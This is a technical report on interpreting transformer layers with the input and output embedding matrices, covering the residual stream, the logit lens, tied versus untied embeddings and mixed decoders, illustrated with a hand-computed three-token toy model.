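# Using input and output embeddings to interpret the layers of a transformer

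## How a transformer turns tokens into vectors and back

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. Given a text, it computes the probability that each entry in a fixed list of words and word pieces comes next. The network handles only vectors, so one matrix at its input turns text into vectors, and another at its output turns vectors into scores for the possible next entries. In both matrices, each row corresponds to one entry in the list. The weights of the layers in between, and the vectors those layers produce, have no such built-in correspondence. This report is about what the two matrices can tell us about those layers.

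The vectors inside a transformer have the same length as the rows of its input and output embedding matrices, so we can multiply a vector from an intermediate layer by either matrix and see which tokens score highest. Whether those tokens tell us anything about the vector depends on what the matrices do when the model runs normally, which we can learn by following a single token through it.

### From token to vector

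A token is a word or a piece of a word, and the vocabulary V is the fixed list of all tokens the model uses, with |V| for its length. Many vocabularies come from byte pair encoding, a compression algorithm that splits rare words into pieces that occur more often. Fairly ordinary words can be split too. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) compares the embeddings of several models with a survey of 360 words, but had to drop 59 words that did not correspond to a single token. Interpreting a vector "in words" therefore always means interpreting it in tokens, some of which are only pieces of words.

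The input embedding matrix W_E has |V| rows and d columns, where d is the width of the model. Widths range from hundreds in small models up to tens of thousands in large ones (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). The model looks up the token's row of W_E, which, written as a column vector, is the starting vector h_0. This is equivalent to multiplying the transpose of W_E by a vector with a 1 in the token's place and 0 everywhere else. Some models also add a vector for the token's position in the text. Others, including those that use the rotary method, bring in position only inside attention, so their h_0 is just the row of W_E.

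Context does not matter at this stage, so the word "bank" gets the same row of W_E in a text about rivers as in one about loans. Kozlowski and colleagues point out that both embedding matrices consist of weights that training fixes for all inputs, whereas the model computes the vectors between them separately for each text.

### What the layers add

The model then passes the vector through L layers, each made of two sublayers. The attention sublayer has several heads, which bring in information from elsewhere in the text. In a decoder-only transformer, the common design for models that generate text, each head assigns weights to only the current and earlier positions, takes the weighted sum of their vectors, and multiplies it by its own matrices. The feed-forward sublayer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting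 number, and multiplies by another matrix to get back to length d.

Neither sublayer replaces the vector it started from. It adds its output to it. Write h_l for the hidden state, the vector that the model holds at one position after layer l, and a_l and f_l for what the attention and feed-forward sublayers of that layer put out. Then, as Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write it,

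h_l = h_(l−1) + a_l + f_l

and if one substitutes this into itself layer after layer, the last hidden state comes out as the token's embedding plus everything that any sublayer has added at that position:

h_L = h_0 + a_1 + f_1 + a_2 + f_2 + … + a_L + f_L

This running sum is called the residual stream. Its additive form motivates applying the input and output embedding matrices to intermediate states, since h_0, h_L and every state between them are partial sums of the same series.

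Each term in the formula depends on the terms before it. For example, the model computes f_1 from h_0 + a_1, and a_2 from the states after layer 1 at this position and all earlier ones. A later sublayer can also cancel a term by adding its negative, and Elhage and colleagues report hints that some attention heads and feed-forward neurons do this. They also point out that the stream must carry information for many more neurons than it has dimensions. A feed-forward sublayer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, 100 neurons per dimension have already added their outputs to the stream, and another 100 have yet to take input from it. Much of the information in the stream may be useful only to later layers and have no direct effect on the prediction of the next token.

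### From vector to probabilities

Before the model scores the vocabulary, it rescales the last hidden state. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the two usual procedures. LayerNorm subtracts from each of the d numbers their mean, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale and adds a learned offset. RMSNorm, which Llama 2 and many later models use, skips the subtraction of the mean and divides by the root mean square,

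RMS(h) = √((h_1² + h_2² + … + h_d²) / d)

where the subscripts here number the coordinates of one vector. Modern models apply such a step to the input of every sublayer as well, but to a copy; the stream itself keeps growing without it. The division is the only part of normalisation that depends on the vector in a nonlinear way. Everything else, as Elhage and colleagues note, is a fixed linear map plus a constant, and one can fold it into the matrix that follows.

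That matrix is the output embedding matrix W_U, also called the unembedding. It too has |V| rows and d columns. Multiplying it by the normalised hidden state gives one number per token, the token's logit:

z = W_U Norm(h_L)

Each logit is a dot product between the hidden state and the token's row of W_U. It is large when the hidden state points the same way as the row, and it grows with the length of the row. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total,

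p(t) = exp(z_t) / Σ_v exp(z_v)

where v runs over the whole vocabulary. Adding the same amount to every logit changes nothing in p, so a single logit has no meaning in isolation; only its distance from the others does.

Since W_U has only d columns, the |V| logits cannot all vary independently. Luo, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Onóna*, restate the known consequence that a table of a model's log-probabilities over many contexts has rank at most d + 1, however large the vocabulary. The d numbers of the hidden state determine the entire distribution, so the token scores contain no additional information.

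### A toy model

The running example is a model small enough to compute by hand. It has a vocabulary of three tokens (cat, sat and mat), width d = 2, a single layer and no normalisation. For the input "cat", the lookup gives h_0 = (1, 0). The layer's two sublayers together add (0, 2), so the last hidden state is h_1 = (1, 2). The logit of "sat" is the dot product of its output embedding, (1, 1), with h_1, which is 1 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 3.

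| Token | Row of W_E | Row of W_U | Logit for h_1 = (1, 2) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | −1 | 1% |
| sat | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 3 | 72% |
| mat | (−1, −1) | (0, 1) | 2 | 27% |

The model predicts "sat", whose logit is one higher than that of "mat", making it e ≈ 2.7 times as probable. The rows for "cat" in W_E and W_U point in opposite directions. This choice is extreme but reasonable, because a row of W_E represents a token that has just occurred, while the matching row of W_U represents the same token as a candidate for the next position, and a word rarely comes immediately after itself.

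The example leaves out normalisation to keep the numbers whole, which makes it less realistic. RMSNorm with all learned scales set to 1 would divide h_1 by about 1.58, and the probabilities would become 62% for "sat", 33% for "mat" and 5% for "cat". The order stays the same because the division shrinks all logits by the same factor, but the probabilities move closer together.

Later comparisons need a measure of how far apart two such distributions are. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, which for distributions p and q is

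KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_t p(t) log₂(p(t) / q(t))

The divergence is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. It is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise. It is asymmetric because it weights each disagreement by the probability that p gives to the token. If p is the toy model's output and q is a uniform guess of one third for each token, the divergence is 0.65 bits. Swapping them raises it to 1.29 bits, mostly because the uniform guess gives "cat" a probability of one third and the model gives it almost none.

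### What it means to share a basis

The coordinates (1, 2) have no meaning apart from the matrices that act on them. If we rotate every vector in the toy model 90° anticlockwise, (x, y) becomes (−y, x). The embedding of "cat" is then (0, 1), the layer adds (−2, 0), and the last hidden state is (−2, 1). The rows of W_U become (0, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, 0), so the logits are still −1, 3 and 2. If we rotate the hidden state but not W_U, the logits are 2, −1 and 1. The model would then predict "cat", even though the hidden state is the same vector described along different axes.

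*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer with RMSNorm computes the same function if one applies the same rotation to the embedding matrix, the inputs and outputs of every layer, and the output matrix. This works because a rotation does not change a vector's length, so rotating before or after dividing by the root mean square gives the same result. Learned scales act on single coordinates, so they must first be merged into the neighbouring matrices. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, which singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal, so *SliceGPT* first converts LayerNorm models to an equivalent RMSNorm form. *ARO* (2026) stresses that the rotation must be the same for the embeddings, all layers and the output head.

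The symmetry also holds in practice. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) applied a random rotation to a trained model whose normalisation is unaffected by rotation. The loss changed far less than it does between training runs with different random seeds. Training still makes some coordinates stand out. In a comparable model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates, they found 20 to 60 coordinates with extreme values at a typical layer. They suspect the cause is the training algorithm, which rescales its updates separately for each coordinate.

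Strictly speaking, two vectors are in the same basis when their coordinates refer to the same axes. The additions guarantee this for all the hidden states of one model, since adding vectors only makes sense when they share axes. Researchers who apply W_U to early hidden states usually also mean that a given direction stands for the same thing in both vectors, so that a matrix trained on one gives sensible results on the other. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish et al., 2026) uses the phrase in this stronger sense when it states that intermediate states often do not share the final layer's basis. The architecture does not enforce the stronger condition. Training fits W_U only to h_L, so a middle layer may use a direction for one purpose while W_U uses it for another, provided that later layers make the conversion.

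### One matrix or two

W_E and W_U have the same shape, so a model can use one matrix for both. Embeddings are called tied when W_E = W_U and untied when the model learns two separate matrices. The case for tying goes back to *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* (Press and Wolf, 2016), which studied recurrent networks, an older design that processes text word by word. Press and Wolf expected similar words to have similar rows in both matrices, because a network should react similarly to synonyms in its input and give similar scores to interchangeable words in its output. Tying cut their large model from 66 to 51 million parameters and improved its perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) on held-out text from 78.4 to 74.3.

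In transformers, the choice of whether to tie the input and output embeddings has come to depend on model size. Lopardo and colleagues found that the two matrices hold more than 73% of all parameters in Pythia 70M but only about 9% in the 2.8-billion-parameter version, so tying them saves a much larger share of a small model's parameters. GPT-2 and Gemma tie their embeddings. The Qwen3 family ties them up to 4 billion parameters and unties them from 8 billion, and *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V3 and OLMo 2 as untied. Size isn't the only factor, since every Pythia model is untied, including the smallest. A separate output matrix also doesn't always improve a small model. In a control experiment, Luo and colleagues untied a 142-million-parameter model, which increased it to 181 million parameters, and its loss was slightly higher than the tied version's, though they trained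 each version only once.

Tying also limits what the two matrices can do without the layers. In a model with no layers, the logits are W_U times the token's embedding, and Elhage and colleagues observe that the best such a model can do is approximate how often each token follows the current one. "Obama" often follows "Barack", but "Barack" rarely follows "Obama". Two separate matrices can represent this asymmetry, but with a shared matrix the layers have to supply it, because the dot product of two rows is the same in either order, ignoring normalisation. The name "unembedding" is misleading even for untied models, since W_U is used to predict the next token and is not the inverse of W_E, which would recover the input token.

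A tied model has one set of token directions for interpreting its intermediate layers, while an untied model has two. In the toy model, which is untied, the direction (1, 0) is the embedding of "cat" under W_E but lowers the logit for "cat" under W_U. How much the two matrices differ in real models has to be measured.

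## Reading hidden states with the output embeddings

In normal operation, a model multiplies only its last hidden state by W_U. The logit lens is the same multiplication applied to an earlier state. One takes the hidden state h_l at some position, passes it through the model's final normalisation, multiplies the result by W_U and applies the softmax:

p_l = softmax(W_U Norm(h_l))

This gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary at any layer and position. It requires no training or labelled examples, and for l = L it gives the model's actual output.

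In the toy model, the first hidden state is h_0 = (1, 0), the embedding of "cat". Its dot products with the rows of W_U are −1 for "cat", 1 for "sat" and 0 for "mat", so "sat" has a probability of about 67% before the layer adds anything. The layer then adds (0, 2), which raises the logits of "sat" and "mat" by 2 each and leaves "cat" at −1. The odds between "sat" and "mat" therefore stay the same, and the layer's only effect on this prediction is to lower the probability of "cat" from 9% to 1%.

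Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, derive the lens from the residual sum. Starting from any layer l, the final logits are

z = W_U Norm(h_l + a_(l+1) + f_(l+1) + … + a_L + f_L)

and setting every term after h_l to zero leaves the logit lens.

### Choices in taking a reading

Each position in a text has its own series of hidden states. A decoder-only model uses the last state in each series to predict the next token, so one compares a reading taken at "cat" with the token that follows "cat".

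Normalisation is easy to overlook, because some descriptions leave it out. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) both define the lens without it. *LogitLens4LLMs* (2025), which describes software for taking such readings, includes it. Omitting it can reverse a conclusion. If the toy model ended with the same RMSNorm as before, the correct readings for "sat" would be 77% at h_0 and 62% at the output. A user who skipped the normalisation would get 67% and 72%, and would wrongly report that the model's confidence rises. Learned scales can even change which token has the highest probability, as can LayerNorm's mean subtraction and learned offset.

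A user also decides where within a layer to read. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count characters, takes readings before the attention sublayer and before the feed-forward sublayer to find where the correct answer's score drops. Suppose that the toy layer's total of (0, 2) consists of (−2, 0) from attention and (2, 2) from the feed-forward sublayer. The state between them is (−1, 0), and there the lens gives "cat" 67% and "sat" only 9%. Someone who read only before and after the whole layer would miss this reversal. Software such as *LogitLens4LLMs* can also record a sublayer's output before it joins the stream. Decoding that output describes a change to the running sum rather than the sum itself.

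The formula assumes that normalisation acts on a copy of the stream and leaves the stream itself unchanged. Post-LN models normalise the stream itself after each addition, so the later terms are no longer simply added together. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) adapts the lens to one such model, the chess network Leela, by setting the outputs of all later sublayers to zero but keeping the later normalisations, without their learned offsets. Leela's tokens are the 64 squares of the board, and the adapted lens passes all of them together through the part of the network that scores moves.

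### Comparing a reading with the final output

Three measures are common. The first is the top token at each layer. The second is the rank of the model's final answer in the earlier reading, from 1 to |V|. The third is the KL divergence between the final distribution and the reading, KL(p_L ‖ p_l), which takes every token into account. In the toy model, without normalisation and with the split just described, the results are as follows.

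| State | cat | sat | mat | Rank of "sat" | KL to final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h_0 = (1, 0) | 9% | 67% | 24% | 1 | 0.08 bits |
| After attention, (−1, 0) | 67% | 9% | 24% | 3 | 2.12 bits |
| h_1 = (1, 2) | 1% | 72% | 27% | 1 | 0 bits |

The top token and the rank are the same at h_0 and h_1, and only the KL divergence shows that the layer changed the distribution. Rank is more informative in larger vocabularies. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a hypothetical twelve-layer model that reads the sequence A B C A B. The token C might enter the top twenty at layer 6 but reach first place only at the last layer, so a list of each layer's top token would not include C until the end.

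All three measures compare readings with the model's final answer, whether or not that answer is correct, so a reading can converge fully on a wrong answer. To find out when a correct answer appears, one has to track the correct token separately.

### The first readings of language models

In *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?* (January 2020), Kao, Wu and colleagues applied BERT's output layer to the hidden states of every layer. BERT is a transformer that attends to the text on both sides of a position and is trained to restore masked tokens. Its output layer contains one hidden layer of its own in addition to a matrix. Kao and colleagues gave several BERT-type models unmasked sentences and counted how often the decoded token matched the input token.

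In most of the models, the intermediate layers scored above 80%, although the output layer had received only last-layer states in training. The exceptions were the static embeddings at layer 0 and the larger version of BERT. One test sentence described a film as "a bittersweet and lyrical mix of elements". Layers 8 and 9 gave back the exact sentence, but layer 12, the last, turned "bittersweet" into "sadseet". Kao and colleagues reasoned that if neighbouring layers hold similar states, repeating layers should do little harm. They ran ALBERT-large, a variant of BERT whose layers all share the same weights, to a depth of 50 layers, and it still restored about 80% of the tokens.

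These accuracy figures are weaker evidence about prediction than they seem. When no token is missing, the correct output for a model that restores missing tokens is the input itself. High accuracy is therefore equally consistent with layers that preserve the input and layers that work out the output.

GPT-2 does not have this ambiguity, because its correct output is the next token. Later in 2020, the blogger nostalgebraist published *interpreting GPT*, the post that named the logit lens. Rai and colleagues call it the first technique to use W_U in this way, but a commenter on the post credited Kao and colleagues with having had essentially the same idea some months earlier.

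The post mainly uses the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, a width of 1,600 and one matrix that serves as both the input and output embeddings for its 50,257 tokens. The input text was a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The main plot is a grid with one column per position and one row for every second layer. Each cell shows the top token, and the cell's colour shows that token's logit. To compute these, nostalgebraist used the normalised vectors before the learned scales and offsets were applied. Other grids show the rank of the final top token and the KL divergence.

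The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense. Later layers gave tokens of the right part of speech or register, and then better guesses, although some columns lacked one of these phases. After "GPT-3, an", early readings were "enormous" and "massive". After "an aut", the reading was first "oreceptor", as in "autoreceptor", and later the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", the reading was "million" for several layers, then settled incorrectly on a comma, where the abstract has "billion". In most columns, the final top token already ranked high by the middle layers.

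The KL divergence fell sharply across the first layer and gradually after that, which nostalgebraist first described as a jump followed by a smooth approach. A commenter objected that KL divergence is not a distance. It does not obey the triangle inequality, so a series of falling values does not trace a path through any space. The post now also includes plots measured against the input, where the jump is smaller. The input embeddings are better for examining how much of the input token survives.

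The readings were different when the model had to copy earlier text. One test text explains that people sometimes use "plasma" to mean a state of matter, and then continues "Other times, when people say". The model correctly predicted "plasma" again, but the word became the top reading only in the last few layers, even though the text up to that point repeats an earlier phrase almost word for word. Another test text repeated itself many times, and the lower half of the network still showed no sign of the pattern after several repetitions.

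There are at least two possible explanations for why "plasma" appears late. Attention may have fetched the word from its earlier position only near the end of the network, or the word may have arrived sooner in a form that W_U does not pick up. The lens cannot distinguish between these explanations. The post demonstrates the lens on a few passages, with most results judged by eye. Its value lay in showing that the readings were often intelligible. Later researchers have measured how predictions develop with depth across many models.

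### Why early decoding can work

Training fits W_U only to the last layer, yet the matrix also gives sensible results at other layers. *interpreting GPT* offers two possible reasons. First, residual connections make it easy for a layer to leave a vector unchanged, so directions tend to keep their meaning unless changing it helps. Second, weight decay penalizes the sum of the squared weights during training. One change of size 12 adds 144 to the penalty, while twelve changes of size 1 add only 12 in total. Weight decay should therefore favor spreading a computation over many layers, each moving the vector a little closer to its final value. The post tests neither reason, and nostalgebraist notes that the abrupt change across the first layer does not fit this explanation.

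An earlier argument is more precise. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, studied image classifiers built from residual blocks, which add their outputs to a running sum as transformer sublayers do. Write ℒ(h) for the loss that results from applying the final classifier directly to a state h, and F_j for what block j adds to h_j. To first order,

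ℒ(h_L) ≈ ℒ(h_l) + Σ_j F_j · ∇ℒ(h_j)

where j runs over the blocks after h_l. Training lowers the left-hand side, and one way to lower it is for each F_j to point against the gradient of the loss at h_j. Each block then also lowers the loss of a direct reading. The approximation is only good when the additions are small compared with the state.

In their experiments, the cosine between a block's output and the gradient was negative throughout, most clearly in the higher blocks. When they attached the classifier after each block of a network's last stage, accuracy rose very gradually from block to block. In two of the four designs, however, the first blocks changed the state by up to twice its length, and removing one of them could ruin the prediction. The argument therefore supports direct readings in late layers much better than in early ones. It may also apply less well to language models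 than to image classifiers, because attention at later positions in a language model uses the same hidden states.

These readings are not guaranteed to make sense. As nostalgebraist points out, a model could perform the same computation as GPT-2 but rotate its vectors arbitrarily at every layer. The vectors would still contain all the information, but the readings would be meaningless. With the split assumed above, the toy model's attention sublayer rotates (1, 0) by 180° to (−1, 0), which changes the reading from "sat" to "cat". The feed-forward sublayer then adds (2, 2), and the output is the same as if the rotation had never happened.

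A sublayer can only add to the hidden state h, so to turn h into Qh, where Q is a rotation matrix, it has to output the difference Qh − h. This can be a large update. If the rotation turns h by a right angle, the difference is √2 times as long as h. Ashkboos and colleagues faced the same constraint when they wanted to use a different rotation for each block of a transformer. To keep the model's output unchanged, they had to insert an additional matrix into every residual connection. Conversely, *Orthogonal and Idempotent Transformations for Learning Deep Neural Networks* (2017) shows that a network with rotations in its residual connections can be rewritten as one with plain connections. The lens can therefore work on one network and fail on another that computes the same function.

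Even with plain connections, layers can differ in which directions they use. Ashkboos and colleagues wanted separate rotations because the directions along which hidden states vary most were not aligned across blocks. Kao and colleagues also doubted that the architecture explains their result, since the base and large versions of BERT have the same residual connections and normalisation, yet their early layers differed widely in accuracy. The lens therefore needs to be checked on each model. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) describes the lens as a standard tool with a well-documented failure at middle layers.

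### What "the model's guess at layer l" means

Researchers often call p_l the model's guess at layer l. In models that leave the stream unnormalised, p_l is exactly what the model would output if no later sublayer added anything at that position. *What do your logits know?* (2026) uses the term "pseudo-logits" for the scores and defines them by this condition.

The condition never holds when the model runs normally. Later sublayers take the vector h_l as input, not the distribution p_l, and may use parts of the vector that hardly affect the token scores. Belrose and colleagues add that zero is a somewhat arbitrary substitute for the missing terms. If the toy layer added (0, 2) for every input, that vector would in effect be a constant of the model. The 9% for "cat" at h_0 would then result from leaving out the constant, and would not reflect how the model processes this particular text.

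The lens also does not estimate what a state will become, which is an advantage for some purposes. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) uses the lens instead of a trained alternative because the question is how close each layer's state already is to one that yields the answer directly.

In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist describes what GPT "believes" after each step. Belrose and colleagues object to treating successive readings as beliefs updated on new evidence. A rational agent cannot expect new evidence to shift its belief in a known direction, because it would already have made that shift. Logit lens readings do shift in known directions, because they systematically give some tokens more or less probability than the final output does. Someone who knew which tokens the reading at layer l underrates could profit on average by betting on them at odds set by that layer's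 probabilities.

If a token is missing from a reading, the state may still contain the information in another form. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), which investigates how models choose between scripts, therefore restricts its readings to the last ten layers, where romanised word pieces are legible. A high probability for a token shows that the state is aligned with that token's row of W_U, but not that the model uses it. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) addresses both problems in transformers that run the same layers repeatedly. Its tasks are built so that every correct intermediate result is a token, and the lens can therefore give its probability after each pass. To test whether the model relies on those results, the study changes the hidden states during a run and observes the effect on the output.

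## Reading hidden states with the input embeddings

Replacing W_U with W_E in the logit lens gives a second reading of a hidden state:

q_l = softmax(W_E Norm(h_l))

This reading shows which input token the state resembles. In a tied model, q_l is identical to the logit lens reading p_l. In an untied model the two can differ completely, as they do at h_0 in the toy model (again without normalisation).

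| State | Matrix | cat | sat | mat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h_0 = (1, 0) | W_E | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| h_0 = (1, 0) | W_U | 9% | 67% | 24% |
| h_1 = (1, 2) | W_E | 27% | 73% | <1% |
| h_1 = (1, 2) | W_U | 1% | 72% | 27% |

Since h_0 is the embedding of "cat", W_E gives "cat", while W_U gives the predicted next token, "sat". At h_1, both matrices rank "sat" first. The score of "cat" under W_E stays at 1 because the layer adds (0, 2), which is orthogonal to the embedding of "cat". The probability of "cat" drops only because the score of "sat" rises from 0 to 2.

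The residual sum gives a general version of this. If the input token t has the embedding e_t, and h_0 is just that embedding, then before normalisation the token's score at layer l is

e_t · h_l = |e_t|² + e_t · (a_1 + f_1 + … + a_l + f_l)

The term |e_t|² is part of the input token's score at every layer, so the input token loses first place only when the sublayers raise other tokens' scores above it or cancel part of its score. With the split of the toy layer assumed earlier, attention cancels that score. The state after attention is (−1, 0), where "cat" scores −1 and W_E gives "mat" a probability of 67%.

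An untied model never multiplies a hidden state by W_E, so q_l, unlike p_l, does not correspond to a possible output of the model. The reading amounts to a similarity search through the vocabulary, and its percentages are not predictions. Many researchers therefore rank tokens by cosine similarity, which divides each dot product by the lengths of both vectors and can change their order. For the state (−7, 3), the dot product is 4 with the toy embedding of "mat" and 3 with that of "sat", but the embedding of "mat" is √2 times as long, so "sat" has the higher cosine similarity.

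### How far apart the two matrices are

Lopardo and colleagues compared W_E and W_U by averaging the cosine between each token's two rows over all tokens. They did this without alignment, after the best rotation of one matrix onto the other, and after the best linear map, fitted by least squares. They also compared the two matrices of an untied model with the single matrix of a similar tied model. They did this for two training runs of OLMo-1B, one untied and one tied, and for Pythia-2.8B (untied) and GPT-Neo-2.7B (tied).

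| Models | Matrices compared | No alignment | Rotation | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Untied input and untied output | 0.012 | 0.440 | 0.574 |
| OLMo-1B | Untied output and tied | 0.014 | 0.669 | 0.719 |
| OLMo-1B | Untied input and tied | 0.001 | 0.420 | 0.525 |
| Pythia and GPT-Neo | Untied input and untied output | −0.001 | 0.456 | 0.518 |
| Pythia and GPT-Neo | Untied output and tied | 0.001 | 0.507 | 0.637 |
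| Pythia and GPT-Neo | Untied input and tied | 0.000 | 0.376 | 0.507 |

We can learn little from the unaligned comparisons with a tied model, because separately trained models have unrelated axes. The values of 0.012 and −0.001 are informative because W_E and W_U in the same model act on the same residual stream. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, plots the cosine for each token in several untied models and finds that a token's rows in W_E and W_U are largely orthogonal, so the near-zero averages are not the result of large positive and negative cosines cancelling out.

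This limits what the logit lens can reveal about an early layer. If a state is exactly the input embedding of "cat", but the row for "cat" in W_U is orthogonal to it, the logit of "cat" is zero and the lens gives no sign that the state is the embedding of "cat".

The matrices share some structure, since a linear map raises the cosine to more than 0.5. Part of that increase comes from the fitting itself, because least squares would give a cosine of roughly √(d/|V|) = √(2560/50257) ≈ 0.23 even for two unrelated random matrices of Pythia-2.8B's size.

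Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, found another difference by comparing models of different sizes. For each model they computed the cosines between all pairs of 20,000 tokens, and they correlated these values across models. For the untied Llama 3 models, the correlations were high for the output matrices but not for the input matrices. But when they approximated each token's embedding as a weighted sum of its ten nearest neighbours, the weights were similar across models even for the input matrices. A token's nearest neighbours in W_E may therefore be more meaningful than its distance from the rest of the vocabulary.

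### Why a tied matrix resembles an output matrix

In both pairs of models, the tied matrix is closer to the untied output matrix than to the untied input matrix. Lopardo and colleagues attribute this to the gradients that the shared matrix receives early in training. The output matrix is directly connected to the loss. If y is the correct next token and h the normalised last state at one position, the gradient for the row of token v in W_U is

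(p(v) − 1) h if v = y, and p(v) h otherwise

Every row of W_U thus receives some gradient at every position, but a row of W_E receives one only when its token occurs in the input. In the untied OLMo-1B, the output matrix had an average cosine similarity of 0.56 to its initial values after 20,000 steps, compared with 0.87 for the input matrix. In a tied OLMo-1B, the output side supplied about 70% of the gradient norm during the first 1,000 steps.

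To test whether the imbalance causes the resemblance, they trained a tied model with the input gradients multiplied by five. After 10,000 steps, its similarity to the untied input matrix was 0.222, compared with 0.216 in an unmodified run, and its similarity to the output matrix was 0.369, compared with 0.384. Both differences are in the predicted direction but small, and they come from a single run per setting. The modified model showed no consistent improvement on downstream tasks.

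Tying may also make the early layers' work harder. Lopardo and colleagues used a tuned lens, which adds a trained affine map before the logit lens at each layer, and measured the KL divergence that remained between the lens's predictions and the model's final output. At the input layer of OLMo-1B, the divergence was about 9.2 bits for the tied model and 7.0 bits for the untied one. The gap narrowed gradually with depth. Tied models in the other families they tested also had higher divergence in early layers. But each lens is trained to match its own model's final output, and the two OLMo models were trained on different versions of the dataset, so the targets differ as well as the embeddings. Lopardo and colleagues also acknowledge that later layers might make up for the difference.

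A tied model uses the same matrix for its input and output embeddings, so the input embeddings do not provide a separate way to read hidden states. Training fits this matrix mainly to prediction, and a high score for a token can mean either that the hidden state retains the token or that the model predicts it next.

Tying also affects how well cosines separate tokens. Guha computed the cosines between the embeddings of different tokens and took the mean plus two standard deviations as an upper limit for incidental similarity. This limit is 0.06 for the untied Qwen3 8B and 0.21 for the tied Qwen3 4B, so a cosine of 0.2 with some token would be notable in the 8B model but not in the 4B. Nearly all the models with limits above 0.2 are tied, although a few tied models have limits below 0.1. A component that all rows share shifts the cosines without affecting the probabilities.

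### How long the input token stays readable

*interpreting GPT* originally concluded that GPT-2 discards its input almost immediately, because early logit lens readings rarely looked like the input token. Its author, nostalgebraist, had expected a U-shaped pattern, in which early layers resemble the input, late layers resemble the output, and middle layers switch from one to the other. An addendum qualifies the conclusion by tracking the input token's rank at each layer. The token falls in rank quickly after the input, but its rank often stays in the hundreds or thousands. A rank of 1,000 is still within the top 2% of GPT-2's vocabulary.

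How well the layers preserved a token depended on its context. Three commas in the same passage had very different ranks across the layers. The layers preserved the first "plasma" in the copying example very well, and nostalgebraist suggested that early layers might retain rare or surprising tokens so that later positions can copy them. This idea does not explain why "G" and "PT" were not well preserved at the first mention of GPT in the other passage.

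A falling rank is hard to interpret in GPT-2 because the model uses the same matrix for its input and output embeddings. Words rarely follow themselves, so a model that predicts well must eventually give the current token a low score in that matrix. The rank may fall for this reason even if the token's identity is still present in other directions. The post considers one way this could happen, in which a state represents "plasma" as the kind of word that comes after "plasma". But nostalgebraist doubted this explanation, because every layer would have to learn the correspondence separately, and because early readings should then look like guesses made without context, whereas many were odd tokens such as "Garland".

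Other tied models behave differently. Belrose and colleagues report that in BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens's top token is often the input token in more than half of the layers. This makes the lens a poor way to read the model's next-token prediction in those layers. But because the input and output embeddings are tied, it also shows that the hidden states still point strongly along the input token's embedding well into the network.

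Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, tested separately whether a token can be read directly from its hidden state and whether the state contains the token's identity at all. They passed 21,723 tokens of text through the 12-layer version of BERT and, for each hidden state, found the nearest input vector in the same sentence. States stayed close to their own input vectors up to layer 4, after which the lookup identified steadily fewer tokens. They then trained a linear map at each layer to recover the input vectors. With this map, the lookup still identified 93% of tokens at the last layer, so most of the information that the direct lookup missed was still in the hidden states and could be recovered linearly.

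The test was easier than a search through the whole vocabulary because there were only 58 candidates per sentence on average. BERT's input vectors also include position, which could help identify the correct token, although Brunner and colleagues cite earlier evidence that BERT discards much of the positional information after layer 3. A map trained on layer 1 identified fewer than 70% of tokens at layers 11 and 12, so the directions that encode a token's identity change with depth.

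They also estimated how much each state depends on its own input token, using gradients with respect to all the input vectors. The token's median share was 30.6% after the first layer and 10.7% after the last. So a token can remain identifiable even when the state depends mostly on other tokens.

BERT's training favours preserving tokens more than next-token prediction does. *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2019) compares masked-word prediction, next-token prediction and translation by checking whether the nearest neighbours of a hidden state come from the same word. Occurrences of "is", "are", "was" and "were" became mixed in the layers of the translation and next-token models, but separated in the model trained to restore masked words. The 93% figure may therefore be too high for a next-token model.

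Direct lookups also become less useful with depth in *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025), which lists the five input embeddings closest to one token's state at successive layers. From layer 8 on, the state can no longer be interpreted through its nearest embeddings. This is a single example, and like the direct lookup in BERT, it cannot show whether information has been lost or is present in another form. The distinction matters for proposals such as *TIDE* (2026), an architecture that supplies the token's identity again at every layer because standard models add it only at the embedding layer. Even when lookups through W_E become less informative with depth, later layers may still have access to the token's identity.

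### Mixing the two matrices

If early states resemble input embeddings and late states resemble output embeddings, one could change matrices gradually. Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues (2025), in *InTraVisTo*, do this in a visualisation tool whose default decoder for layer l is

W_mix = (1 − l/L) W_E + (l/L) W_U

The matrix used to read the hidden states equals W_E at the input and W_U at the last layer. The hidden states are normalised by their root mean square, and applying the final layer's learned scales is optional. Training fits those scales together with W_U, so there is no particular reason for them to suit W_E.

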